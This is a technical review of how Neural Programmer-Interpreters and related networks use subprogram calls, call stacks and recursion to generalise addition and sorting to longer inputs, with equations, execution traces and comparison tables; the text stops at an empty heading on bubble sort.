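# Subprograms and recursion in neural networks: Neural Programmer-Interpreters and generalisation to longer inputs

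## Why networks fail on longer inputs, and what subprograms might change

In neural program induction, a neural network learns from examples to carry out a procedure, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list. As *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (Kant, 2018) explains, the network learns to mimic the program's behaviour without writing the program down. This makes it hard to establish that the imitation is exact. Researchers usually test it by training a network on short inputs and trying it on long ones, where it often fails. *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) proposed a remedy from ordinary software, letting the network call learned subprograms. This report mainly covers that system, the Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI), and its successors, together with later networks that call themselves recursively.

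### Fitting the lengths or learning the procedure

Column addition shows why networks can fail on longer inputs. A pupil who adds 47 and 85 on paper starts with the rightmost column, writes 2, carries 1, then moves one column to the left and repeats the process. The procedure doesn't depend on the number of columns, so a pupil who has mastered it on three-digit numbers can also add thirty-digit numbers. A neural network that answers every three-digit sum correctly may have learned this procedure, or it may have learned something that gives the same answers up to three digits and wrong answers beyond. Testing it on three-digit sums cannot show which it has learned.

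Length generalisation means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in the training data. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, describe it as a test of whether a network has learned an algorithm or only heuristics that depend on length. They also prove a result for a simplified kind of transformer (the architecture behind most current language models). If two such transformers agree on every input up to a certain length, which depends on their size, they agree on inputs of every length. This guarantee doesn't apply when the training data stop short of that length, however many short examples they include.

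Success on long inputs can also mislead, because a model may have fitted only the typical cases. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, studied a network that repeats the same few layers as many times as the input has symbols. Their trained models correctly added more than 99% of random numbers far longer than the training examples, but failed on sums in which a carry runs through many columns. Random tests hardly ever contain such sums, since the chance of a carry travelling k places in binary is 2 to the power −k. In 94% of 1,121 training runs of a decimal addition model, each from a different random starting point, the error rate passed one half once the carry ran for seven to nine digits. Adding long carries to the training data, which used 20-digit numbers, did not fix the problem, as the models then usually handled carries of length 20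 but not of length 30.

Neural networks still struggle with longer inputs after several generations of architecture. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes addition models that drop from near-perfect accuracy to guessing once the input exceeds the training range. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still uses binary addition as its main task, with training below 20 digits and tests up to 60, because plain transformers struggle with it unless the input includes index hints, which are labels that show which digits belong together. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) lists input formats that match the structure of the task and a few long training examples as partial remedies. Henry and colleagues call language models' ability to extrapolate astonishing, but according to *The Expressive Power of Low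 Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), it remains hard, even with careful tuning, to make models work reliably on inputs many times longer than those in training.

### Networks that read sequences

Much of the early work used recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates at every step from the new symbol and the previous state. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, write this as

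$$h_t = \mathrm{sigm}(W^{hx}x_t + W^{hh}h_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = W^{yh}h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step t, $h_t$ the hidden state and $y_t$ the output. The matrices W hold the learned weights, and the function sigm squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The same weights serve at every step, so the network accepts inputs of any length. Whether its answers stay correct is another matter.

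A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what enters its memory. A stored value stays unchanged until a gate lets in something new, so information can last for many steps. Everything the LSTM retains about earlier symbols is held in this memory, which has a fixed size.

In a sequence-to-sequence model, one LSTM reads the whole input into a single vector, and a second LSTM writes the output from that vector, symbol by symbol. This worked well for translation, but Kaiser and Sutskever point out in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) that the fixed-size vector is an obvious bottleneck for algorithms. Attention removes this bottleneck by letting the second network use any part of the input at each step, but the model still fails on longer inputs. Kaiser and Sutskever trained an LSTM with attention to add binary numbers of up to 20 bits.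 It added 20-bit numbers without error, but got 73% of 25-bit sums right and no 100-bit sums right.

### Small errors compound

Networks fail on longer inputs partly because longer inputs take more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. If a network performs each step correctly with probability $p$, errors are independent, and later steps never repair earlier mistakes, it completes $t$ steps correctly with probability $p^t$. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a network that adds one digit per step would appear accurate on three-digit sums, getting 99.7% of them right, but it would complete 1,000 steps without error with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

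In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that the success rate falls to $s$ after $\ln s / \ln p$ steps, where $p$ is the accuracy per step. Higher accuracy allows more steps, but any error rate above zero still sets a limit. For an even chance of success, the limit is about 690 steps at 99.9% accuracy and about 6,900 at 99.99%.

The assumptions are convenient but false. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, one word per turn, which required no planning. Most models were near-perfect on the first step. Without intermediate reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. The team planted wrong totals in the conversation and showed that earlier errors make later ones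 more likely. Models that reason before they answer did not show this effect, and GPT-5 (2025) could execute more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested language models without code execution or other tools on long additions and two other repetitive tasks. None of the 19 accuracy curves fit a constant, independent error rate. Accuracy stayed high on short inputs and then collapsed, at lengths from 7 to 344 depending on the model and task. Extrapolating from short inputs therefore overestimates such models' accuracy on long ones.

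Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that correctness need not decay exponentially with length, because the reliability of a long text depends on a few decision points. This is plausible for prose, but it hardly applies to column addition, where one wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

### The hidden state picks up the training length

Step 1,000 may well be harder for a recurrent network than step 10, which the compounding calculation does not account for. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) suggests that networks come to depend on features of the training examples that are irrelevant to the procedure, such as their length. A network trained only on sums of up to 20 digits could use its hidden state to count columns and stop at the twentieth, and this would never cause an error during training.

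Cai and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) provide more direct evidence from recurrent language models in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. They propose that these models fail on long inputs because the hidden state drifts into regions that training never covered. In one model with a training length of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), the spread of values in the state had almost doubled by position 8,192. To correct this, they trained the models for a further 500 steps, roughly 0.1% of the original training budget, and started each sequence from the final state of a different sequence instead of from zero. Models with a training length of about 2,000 tokens then handled sequences of 128,000.

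Their main measure was how well a model predicts text, where a few errors matter far less than in a thousand-digit sum. Even so, the result indicates that much of the failure comes from the limited range of states covered in training, rather than from recurrence itself. One can widen that range, as Buitrago Ruiz and Gu did, or use subprograms to try to keep the state within it.

### Subprograms, the call stack and recursion

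A subprogram is a named, reusable procedure that a program can start and that returns control to its caller when it ends. With two of them, column addition takes a few lines:

```
ADD:
    if the current column has no digits and no carry, return
    ADD_COLUMN      (write one digit and record any carry)
    MOVE_LEFT
    ADD
```

When ADD calls ADD_COLUMN, the computer suspends ADD and puts it on the call stack, a list of suspended callers and the state each needs to resume. When ADD_COLUMN ends, the computer takes ADD off the stack and continues from its next line.

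The last line makes ADD recursive, meaning it calls itself on a smaller problem. In Cai and colleagues' account, recursion has a base case, which ends without another self-call, and reduction rules, which bring every other problem closer to a base case. ADD's base case is an empty column, and its reduction rule is to add one column and leave the rest to a new call. For 47 + 85, ADD runs four times. The first three runs write 2, 3 and 1 (the 1 comes from the carry alone), and the fourth reaches an empty column and returns.

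ADD is also tail-recursive, because the self-call is the last thing it does. The caller has no work left, so the computer can drop it from the stack, which therefore doesn't grow with the length of the numbers. Quicksort, which splits a list in two and calls itself on each part, is not tail-recursive. When its first self-call returns, it still has to sort the second part, so the stack must keep a record of where that part is.

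Tail recursion and loops can behave very differently in a neural network, though they are nearly equivalent to a programmer. A loop usually carries the hidden state from one step to the next, so by the thousandth column the state has been affected by the previous 999. If each recursive call starts with a fresh hidden state instead, ADD begins the thousandth column exactly as it began the first.

The network then has very little to learn for ADD_COLUMN. Blanks aside, the input is two decimal digits and a carry, and short sums can contain all 200 combinations. If the network always responds to the same input in the same way and gets all 200 right, it makes no errors in ADD_COLUMN that could compound over a longer sum. But something outside the network must store the digits and keep track of the current column, and the network must still choose the right subprogram to call at each step. A person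 or a learning method must also have already divided addition into ADD_COLUMN and MOVE_LEFT.

### What the training data give away

Systems differ greatly in how much of that division they receive ready-made. The same sum illustrates the levels.

| Supervision | What the learner receives for 47 + 85 |
|---|---|
| Full execution trace | Every call, argument, action and return: ADD calls ADD_COLUMN, which writes 2, records a carry and returns, and so on |
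| Flat trace | The elementary actions only: write 2, record a carry, move left, write 3, and so on |
| Reward from a test of the result | A score for each attempt, for instance 1 if the answer row reads 132 and 0 if it does not |
| Input-output pairs | The question 47 + 85 and the answer 132 |
| No information on how to divide the task | Neither the names of the subprograms, nor their number, nor where one ends and the next begins |

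This is a rough scale, and its rows overlap. A pass-or-fail test, or post-condition, gives less information than the answer itself, but a system that learns from such tests may start with a hand-written list of subprograms. The last row concerns only the division, and a learner there still needs answers or rewards to learn from. Weak training data can also be combined with a lot of built-in structure. *Neural Programmer* (2015) presents a network that learns to answer questions about tables from only the question, the table and the answer, but its designers supply the list of basic operations.

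### The networks of 2014 to 2016

Training on input-output pairs was the norm when NPI appeared. The best-known model of the period was the Neural Turing Machine, which Graves, Wayne and Danihelka introduced in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014). It connects a network, called the controller, to a separate memory matrix. The controller reads and writes by spreading its attention over the matrix's rows, and because these operations are smooth, gradient descent can train the whole system from examples. The model was trained to copy sequences of 1 to 20 random vectors. A plain LSTM trained on the same task deteriorated rapidly beyond length 20. The Neural Turing Machine copied 50 vectors with very few mistakes, and at length 120 its one serious error was to duplicate a vector, which pushed all the later ones back a step. Its memory use matched the procedure a programmer would write, which stores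 each vector in the next location, returns to the start and reads the vectors out in order. It was less successful at counting. When it had to repeat a sequence more times than in training, it kept copying the sequence but could no longer stop at the right point.

Other designs soon followed. Some added a stack to a recurrent network, and others added pointers into the input or a set of predefined operations on memory. They often worked on longer inputs than they were trained on, but seldom on inputs of any length. In Kaiser and Sutskever's comparison, the best of 729 stack-equipped networks trained on numbers of up to 20 bits solved 88% of 100-bit additions but no 200-bit additions.

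Like the other models in this family, NPI has a store outside the network, a scratch pad with movable pointers. Unlike them, it could call subprograms from a learned library and return from them through a call stack, and it learned from full execution traces. Cai and colleagues knew of no other model at the time that was trained without input-output pairs. Reed and de Freitas defended using a small number of rich examples instead of a very large number of poor ones, and compared this to the reason for sending children to school. Kant accepts that the traces provide solid training but considers them a significant hurdle if the aim is to learn procedures that nobody yet knows how to carry out efficiently.

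## How the Neural Programmer-Interpreter calls subprograms, and what it learned

NPI has three learned parts: an encoder that turns whatever is in view into a list of numbers, a controller that chooses the next call, and a memory that holds a vector for each program. Reed and de Freitas used this design to add numbers, sort arrays, and move a camera around 3D models of cars until it reached a standard view. Only the encoder and the elementary actions differed between tasks. Addition and sorting matter most here because Reed and de Freitas tested them on inputs longer than those in training.

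### One step of the controller

At step $t$ the controller receives an observation $e_t$, which is the part of the environment currently in view, and the arguments $a_t$ that the caller passed on. In these experiments the arguments are always three whole numbers. It also receives the embedding $p_t$ of the program it is running and its own hidden state $h_{t-1}$ from the previous step. From these it first computes an encoding $s_t$ of the situation and a new hidden state:

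$$s_t = \mathrm{Encode}(e_t, a_t), \qquad h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(s_t, p_t, h_{t-1})$$

Three further networks then turn the new hidden state into the outputs of the step:

$$r_t = \mathrm{End}(h_t), \qquad k_t = \mathrm{Key}(h_t), \qquad a_{t+1} = \mathrm{Arguments}(h_t)$$

The encoder merges the observation and the arguments into a vector of fixed length. For addition, the environment is a scratch pad with four rows, which hold the two input numbers, the carries and the answer. Each row has a pointer to one of its cells, and the encoder takes in only those four cells and the arguments:

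$$s_t = \mathrm{MLP}(d_1, d_2, d_3, d_4, a_t)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_4$ are the symbols under the pointers of rows 1 to 4, and MLP is an ordinary feed-forward network. The controller doesn't receive the rest of the pad, so its input is the same size for a 3,000-digit sum as for a three-digit one. In the car task, the encoder is an image network that takes pixels as input. The controller can use any kind of observation, as long as the encoder turns it into a vector of the right length.

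The controller is an LSTM with two layers of 256 units, and it uses the same weights for every program. A learned vector called the program embedding determines whether it behaves as ADD or CARRY, much as the program loaded into a general-purpose computer determines what the computer does. This design also let Reed and de Freitas add a new program, MAX, to a trained model by learning new embeddings while keeping the other weights fixed.

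Each step has three outputs. The number $r_t$ is the probability that the running program should now return control to its caller. The vector $k_t$ is a key for finding the next program, and $a_{t+1}$ holds the arguments for that program. To find the program, the interpreter compares $k_t$ with a stored key for each program in the memory and takes the best match:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; M^{key}_i \cdot k_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = M^{prog}_{i^*}$$

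Suppose the stored keys were (1, 0) for ADD1 and (0, 1) for LSHIFT, and the controller produced (0.9, 0.2). The dot products would be 0.9 and 0.2, so the interpreter would run ADD1. Keys can be much shorter than embeddings because they are only used to distinguish programs, while an embedding has to hold enough information to guide a whole sequence of steps.

### Calling, resetting and returning

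A hand-written procedure called RUN turns these choices into calls. In plain notation it reads:

```
RUN(program i, arguments a):
    h = 0                               (state reset)
    r = 0
    p = embedding of program i
    while r < 0.5:
        s = encode(environment, a)
        h = LSTM(s, p, h)
        r = end(h);  k = key(h);  a2 = arguments(h)
        j = the program whose stored key best matches k
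        if i is ACT:  change the environment as a and p direct
        otherwise:    RUN(j, a2)
```

When ADD calls ADD1, RUN starts a second copy of itself for ADD1. The first copy pauses and keeps ADD's hidden state, embedding and arguments. Paused copies like this one form the call stack. ADD1 starts with a hidden state of zero, so ADD's state can influence it only through the arguments and the scratch pad. Once ADD1's return probability reaches 0.5, its copy ends and ADD resumes from the state it had before the call.

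RUN calls itself for every subprogram, whether or not the learned program is recursive. None of the programs in the original experiments called itself.

RUN also returns nothing to the caller. A subprogram can pass on a result only by changing the environment, for instance by writing a 1 in the carry row for a later call to read. Subprograms make all such changes by calling the program ACT, which moves a pointer, writes a digit or makes some other elementary change, depending on its arguments. ACT calls no other program, so every chain of calls ends with it.

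The stack is only implicit in RUN. Li, Tarlow and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Program Lattices*, rewrote the model so that the stack appears in the equations, and gave the controller a choice between three moves at each step:

| Move | Hidden state for the next step | Program for the next step | Stack of waiting callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OP (elementary action) | The LSTM's new state | Unchanged | Unchanged |
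| PUSH (call) | Zero | The called program | Gains the caller's state, program and arguments |
| POP (return) | The caller's saved state | The caller | Loses its top entry |

In RUN, a program can make a last call in the same step in which it decides to return, but in Li and colleagues' version returning takes a separate step. Li and colleagues regard the two versions as essentially the same model.

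### Adding 96 and 125

Reed and de Freitas printed a trace that their trained model produced for 96 + 125. All four pointers start in the rightmost column. The listing below covers that column and adds the number of callers waiting on the stack and the pointer positions after each line. Positions count columns from the right and appear in the order first number, second number, carry, answer.

```
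Step                     Waiting   Pointers
ADD                      0         1 1 1 1
  ADD1                   1         1 1 1 1
    WRITE OUT 1          2         1 1 1 1    (6 + 5 = 11)
    CARRY                2         1 1 1 1
      PTR CARRY LEFT     3         1 1 2 1
      WRITE CARRY 1      3         1 1 2 1
      PTR CARRY RIGHT    3         1 1 1 1
  LSHIFT                 1         1 1 1 1
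    PTR INP1 LEFT        2         2 1 1 1
    PTR INP2 LEFT        2         2 2 1 1
    PTR CARRY LEFT       2         2 2 2 1
    PTR OUT LEFT         2         2 2 2 2
```

Lines that begin with WRITE or PTR are calls to ACT, which Reed and de Freitas translated into readable form. ADD1 adds a single column. With 6 and 5 under the input pointers and no carry, the controller must call WRITE with the arguments for "answer row" and "1", and then call CARRY. CARRY steps one column to the left in the carry row, writes a 1 and steps back. LSHIFT then moves all four pointers to the tens column.

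In the tens column, ADD1 adds 2, 9 and the carry to get 12, writes 2 and calls CARRY again. In the hundreds column, it adds the carry to the 1 of 125, writes 2 and returns without calling CARRY. The answer row now contains 221.

The whole sum takes 21 elementary actions, with eight in each column that produces a carry and five in the last. At five to eight actions per column, a 3,000-digit sum takes between 15,000 and 24,000. Yet the stack never holds more than three callers, and most programs stay short however long the numbers are. For example, CARRY always has three steps and LSHIFT four.

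ADD is the exception because its hidden state carries over from one column to the next without a reset. It makes two calls for every column, so by the end of a 3,000-digit sum, the state used to choose between "another column" and "stop" has been updated about 6,000 times. The reset therefore limits how many updates accumulate during the work inside a column, but not during the loop over columns.

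### Learning from traces

For each step, a training trace contains the input (the observation, the running program and its arguments) and the correct output (the next program, its arguments and whether to return). Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the correct outputs as probable as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum \log P(\xi^{out} \mid \xi^{inp}; \theta)$$

Here $\xi^{inp}$ and $\xi^{out}$ are the inputs and outputs of one trace, and the sum runs over all traces. Each step contributes three terms, one for each output of the controller:

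$$\log P(i_{t+1} \mid h_t) + \log P(a_{t+1} \mid h_t) + \log P(r_t \mid h_t)$$

If the model gives the right program a probability of 0.9, the right arguments 0.8 and the right decision about returning 0.95, the step contributes ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.95, or about −0.38, to the objective. A step where all three probabilities are 1 contributes zero. The objective has no separate term for the final answer, which counts only through the steps in the trace that write its digits.

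During training, the model also receives the correct program at every step, even when it would have chosen a different one. In use, it continues from its own choices, so a single wrong pointer move can put the pointer on cells that the model didn't learn to handle from the training traces.

Each subprogram starts from a zero state, so the training program can cut a trace into separate pieces, one for each call. The piece for ADD1 contains the call to CARRY as a single step, and the steps inside CARRY form their own piece. The model can then train on all the pieces in parallel.

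This saves a lot of memory. To train an LSTM, the computer must keep the state from every step of a sequence until it has calculated the weight updates. Bubble sort produces very long sequences because it repeatedly sweeps through the array from left to right, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and then returns to the start. In Reed and de Freitas's traces, an array of 20 numbers gets 20 sweeps, and each sweep with its return takes 78 pointer moves. A flat trace of the whole sort would have about 1,600 elementary actions. With subprograms, the longest piece is the main program BUBBLESORT, with about 40 steps (20 sweeps and 20 returns). The flat trace grows with the square of the array's length, while the pieces grow only in proportion to it.

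Cutting up the traces also lets the trainer choose which programs to practise. Reed and de Freitas used an adaptive curriculum, in which examples of a program come up more often while the model is still bad at it. If $\epsilon_j$ is the average prediction error on program $j$, the chance of drawing an example of that program is

$$q_j = \frac{\exp(\epsilon_j/\tau)}{\sum_m \exp(\epsilon_m/\tau)}$$

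where the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the choice favours the worst programs. With $\tau = 0.1$, a program with an error of 0.3 would come up about seven times as often as one with an error of 0.1. They re-estimated the errors every 1,000 training steps, and found that this worked much better than the best curriculum they had designed by hand.

### What the designers supplied

The amount of ready-made structure is easy to underestimate, because some of it lies in the traces and some in the environment.

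| Task | Supplied by hand | Left for the network to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The programs ADD, ADD1, CARRY and LSHIFT, and which calls which; a pad with four rows; a pointer for each row and its starting place; the actions "move" and "write" | The sum of two digits and a carry; when to call CARRY; the order of the steps inside each program; when to stop |
| Sorting | BUBBLESORT and its subprograms; two pointers for comparing neighbours; the action "swap"; a third pointer that counts sweeps; a signal that a pointer has reached the start or end of the array | Which of two digits is larger; when to swap; when a sweep is over; when the whole sort is over |

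The controller cannot determine how many sweeps it has made from the two numbers under its comparing pointers. Reed and de Freitas noted that sorting arrays of different lengths requires some information about the length and the steps taken so far. They therefore put a counter into the environment, in the form of a pointer that moves one place for every sweep. The sort is finished when this pointer reaches the end of the pad.

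Leaving out one symbol can break the program. Cai and colleagues, who wrote their own Neural Programmer-Interpreter because no public version existed, first gave each cell ten possible symbols, one for each digit. ADD did not stop properly until they added an eleventh to mark the end of the input.

Researchers also choose in advance how to divide the task into subprograms, and several divisions would work. In Reed and de Freitas's list of programs, ADD calls LSHIFT after ADD1 has returned, whereas in Li and colleagues' version ADD1 calls LSHIFT itself. The network copies whichever arrangement the traces contain rather than discovering one, and a program that can generate such traces can already do the addition.

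The experiments could show whether a network trained on demonstrations of a procedure for adding or sorting small inputs will carry it out correctly on large ones, but they could not show that a network can find such a procedure itself.

### Sorting up to length 60

For the main sorting test, Reed and de Freitas trained NPI on arrays of single-digit numbers, using 64 traces for each length from 2 to 20, or 1,216 in all. The trained model could sort arrays of up to about 60 numbers, three times the longest training length. The baseline, a sequence-to-sequence LSTM with the same number of layers and units, failed beyond length 25 when trained on 1,216 examples.

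When NPI failed at length 60 and above, its pointers swept across the array for the wrong number of steps, and Reed and de Freitas concluded that the limit was related to counting. A sweep over 60 numbers makes 59 comparisons within a single call to the subprogram BUBBLE, while the longest sweep in training made 19. BUBBLE's hidden state carries over from one comparison to the next, as ADD's does between the columns of a sum, so the failures occurred in a loop that runs without a state reset.

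A second test fixed the input length at 20 numbers and varied the number of training examples. NPI began to learn from two traces and sorted almost perfectly after eight. The baseline needed 64 examples before it began to learn and over 250 to sort well. However, each NPI trace provides far more training than a baseline example. One trace of a 20-number sort shows 20 sweeps of 19 comparisons each, so eight traces train NPI on 3,040 separate demonstrations of whether to swap two numbers.

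In a harsher test, Cai and colleagues trained NPI on 100 traces of arrays with at most two numbers, then tried it on 30 random arrays of each longer length. The ordinary, non-recursive program sorted 6.7% of the arrays of length 3, 10% of those of length 4, and none of length 8 or more. A sweep over two numbers makes exactly one comparison, so the rule "compare once, then go back" fits every sweep in the training data, and nothing in the call structure rules it out. NPI learned the wrong rule for repeating its subprograms, even though it had the right ones in the right order.

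These results date from 2015 and 2017, and sorting arrays longer than those seen in training no longer requires a call stack. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes transformers that learn one of two procedures, depending on the random starting point. Of the models that learned the "two-stage" procedure, all those trained on arrays of at least 16 items sorted the longest test arrays essentially perfectly. With shorter training arrays, the results varied from run to run.

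### Addition at 3,000 digits

NPI did much better at addition. Reed and de Freitas trained it on 32 examples for each length from 1 to 20 digits, and it was correct at every length they tried, up to 3,000 digits. Cai and colleagues trained on 200 traces of sums with at most three digits, and their non-recursive version was still correct at 5,000 digits.

ADD has the same kind of open-ended loop as BUBBLE, so the contrast with sorting needs explaining. One likely reason is that a column of digits looks the same wherever it stands, and an empty current column on the pad shows when to stop. Cai and colleagues' training sums also varied between one and three columns, so no fixed number of repetitions would have fitted them all. Neither team tested this interpretation directly.

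NPI generalises less well to longer sums when it is trained on few traces. Li and colleagues trained their own version on sums of 1 to 10 digits and tested it on sums of up to 1,000 digits. With 16 full traces for each length, it could add much longer numbers, but with one trace for each length, it failed beyond the ten digits it was trained on. The results also depended somewhat on the random starting point, so they trained each model from 100 starting points, repeatedly drew 25 of these at random, and kept the best of each draw as measured on a separate set of ten-digit sums. Their published averages therefore describe the best of 25 training runs, and a single run could do worse.

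### Calls, local views and richer supervision

Unlike the sequence-to-sequence LSTM, NPI had subprograms, worked through a few cells at a time, and learned from traces rather than from answers. Any of these differences could explain why it did better.

Reed and de Freitas's baselines for addition separate some of these factors. Their plain version had to continue a string such as 90X160X with the digits 250. It managed one or two digits reliably and never reached 20 digits. They then made the task easier in two ways. In the "stacked" version, the two numbers arrive in reverse order, one above the other, so the network reads one column of the sum at each step, but it writes its answer only after it has read everything. In the "easy" version, it writes each digit of the answer as soon as it has read that column.

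The stacked version barely got beyond five digits, even with far more data than NPI. The easy version, with twice as many examples as NPI, reached just over 2,000 digits. Both received properly aligned digits, but the easy version could also finish each column while it was in view, so it had to remember only the carry. That change alone extended the range, without subprograms, pointers or traces.

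Reed and de Freitas drew much the same lesson. They wrote that locality of computation greatly affects generalisation, and that NPI appeared to benefit because it was trained to move its pointers so that each operation needs only local information. NPI still generalised over a longer range on this task, from half as many examples. It also used its pointer movements to do the alignment that a person did for the easy baseline, although a person also wrote the procedure that generated those movements.

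NPI's lead over the easy baseline was wider when data were scarce. Li and colleagues gave the baseline 32 examples per length, twice as many as their own models got, and it still did clearly worse than NPI with 16 traces per length. A flat LSTM without the special format could not fit training sums of more than four or five digits.

Other researchers taught networks to add without subprograms. *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2015) used a recurrent controller that moves a read head over a grid, one cell at a time. The controller learned from the correct digits of the answer and a reward each time it wrote one of them, without being shown how to move the head. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans, 2016) trained an LSTM on rewards alone. The closest thing to a missing control is *Exact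 Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025), which trained a small network on an expert's flat traces, without calls or any record of the expert's internal state.

| System | Subprograms | Training signal | Length of training sums, in digits | Correct at, in digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPI (Reed and de Freitas) | Yes | Full execution traces | 1 to 20 | 3,000, the longest tried |
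| NPI, non-recursive (Cai and colleagues) | Yes | Full execution traces | Up to 3 | 5,000, the longest tried |
| "Easy" baseline (Reed and de Freitas) | No | Input-output pairs | 1 to 20 | Just over 2,000 |
| Read-head controller (Zaremba and colleagues) | No | Correct digits and rewards | Increased until it solved 100-digit sums | 1,000, in all ten runs |
| LSTM policy (Nachum and colleagues) | No | Rewards only | Up to 33 | 2,000, in two of five runs |
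| Linear agent (Papazov and colleagues) | No | Flat traces | Up to 3 | 2,450, the limit of the computer's memory |

The experiments differ in too many ways to rank them, but they show that a network can add numbers thousands of digits long without calling subprograms.

Papazov and colleagues' result is the most informative of these, because their agent resembles NPI in nearly everything except the calls. It reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol and moves by at most one cell. Its hidden state updates as $h_{t+1} = A(x_t)h_t$, where the symbol $x_t$ selects the matrix $A(x_t)$. It learned decimal addition from only 225 traces: all 100 pairs of single digits, 100 pairs of three-digit numbers that repeat one digit, and 25 random pairs.

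The tests included the repeated-digit sums on which the Neural GPU (the network of repeated layers that Price and colleagues studied) tends to fail. A single sum at 2,450 digits takes roughly 12 million actions, and the agent never resets its hidden state during the sum. So, at least for addition, a network needs neither a call stack nor a state reset to work reliably on inputs far longer than those it trained on.

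The agent had help from an expert program, written for the purpose, that produced the traces. The designers also gave the hidden state exactly as many dimensions as that program has states, which is 20 for decimal addition. This makes it hard for the network to store anything irrelevant, such as a count of columns.

The size of the state also mattered greatly in Zaremba and colleagues' experiments. To separate choosing actions from learning the procedure, they also trained controllers with the correct actions provided. One task was to reverse a sequence, which requires the head to move right to an end marker and then come back. A controller with no memory learned this perfectly and was still correct after 20,000 steps. Even with the correct actions provided in training, LSTM controllers trained on sequences of up to ten symbols learned to predict a turn after at most ten steps, and their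 predictions of the right move became less certain on longer sequences.

Removing the memory is not a general solution, because the memoryless controller failed at addition, which requires storing the carry. NPI stores the carry on the scratch pad, so its hidden state needs to track little more than the current step inside a program. Fox, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Parametrized Hierarchical Procedures for Neural Programming*, kept only this step tracking, replacing the LSTM's state with a program counter, a single number that goes up by one after each statement. Their version of ADD1 calls the writing procedure when the counter is 0 and the carrying procedure when it is 1. They kept the call stack and report that this model is easier to learn than NPI.

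Restricting the state also helps in sorting. The network in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) must reduce its state to a few bits per item after every step, which prevents it from carrying arbitrary information through a long run. After training only on arrays of length 16, it applied its learned rule to arrays of length 64 and 128. This again depended on detailed supervision, since the network did not generalise reliably without an extra training signal for one part of its state.

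For addition, the evidence favours the objection that the local view and rich supervision explain most of NPI's ability to handle longer inputs. The local view made the largest difference in Reed and de Freitas's comparison. Detailed traces mainly reduced the amount of training data: NPI needed 640 examples and Papazov and colleagues' agent needed 225, while Zaremba and colleagues trained each model on 30 million characters. Subprogram calls help more clearly during training, where they split each long demonstration into many short ones.

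The experiments don't show whether calls helped NPI learn to sort, because its controller was never trained on the same bubble-sort traces without the calls. Reed and de Freitas expected that such a flat version could learn to sort short arrays, but the traces soon became too long for their machines' memory. Even with calls, the sorting program was not reliable at every length. NPI resets its hidden state only when a new call begins, and in their traces a sweep across the whole array is a single call to BUBBLE, however long the array is.

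## Training the network to call itself

NPI's failures on long arrays occur in loops that run without a state reset. Cai and colleagues removed those loops by rewriting the training traces so that the program calls itself for the next repetition instead of repeating a step inside one long call. The architecture stayed almost the same because RUN already handles a self-call like any other call, although Reed and de Freitas's traces had never contained one.

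### ADD with a loop and with a self-call

Both versions of addition use the same scratch pad and the same subprograms. For a two-digit sum with no final carry, the traces differ only in how ADD continues after a column:

```
Loop                       Recursion
ADD                        ADD
  ADD1                       ADD1
  LSHIFT                     LSHIFT
  ADD1                       ADD
  LSHIFT                       ADD1
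                               LSHIFT
                               ADD      (empty column: returns)
```

In the loop, ADD makes two calls per column, so at the start of column $k$ it computes

$$h_{2k-1} = \mathrm{LSTM}(s_{2k-1},\, p_{ADD},\, h_{2k-2})$$

where $h_{2k-2}$ depends on all the earlier columns. In the recursive version, every column starts with

$$h_1 = \mathrm{LSTM}(s_1,\, p_{ADD},\, 0)$$

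where $s_1$ encodes only the arguments and the four symbols under the pointers. If the same symbols appear in the first column and the thousandth, the network computes the same state and makes the same choice. Nothing in its input records how many columns came before. The carry isn't lost, because it is on the pad.

Each call to ADD takes at most three steps. The pointers move during the second step, so the hidden state of a call depends on at most two neighbouring columns. Short sums can contain every such pair, which later allowed Cai and colleagues to prove the recursive program correct for all lengths.

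With the full training set of 200 traces, the recursive and looping versions were both correct at every length up to 5,000 digits. They differed when Cai and colleagues trained them on only five one-digit sums and tested them on longer sums made of the same digit pairs. For example, a network trained on 8 + 2 and 2 + 3 had to add 822 and 233. Only the recursive version could do this. In the recursive traces, the network always calls ADD after LSHIFT, and the new call either adds or returns, depending on the column in view. The network can learn both responses from one-digit sums.

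### Partial and full recursion in bubble sort

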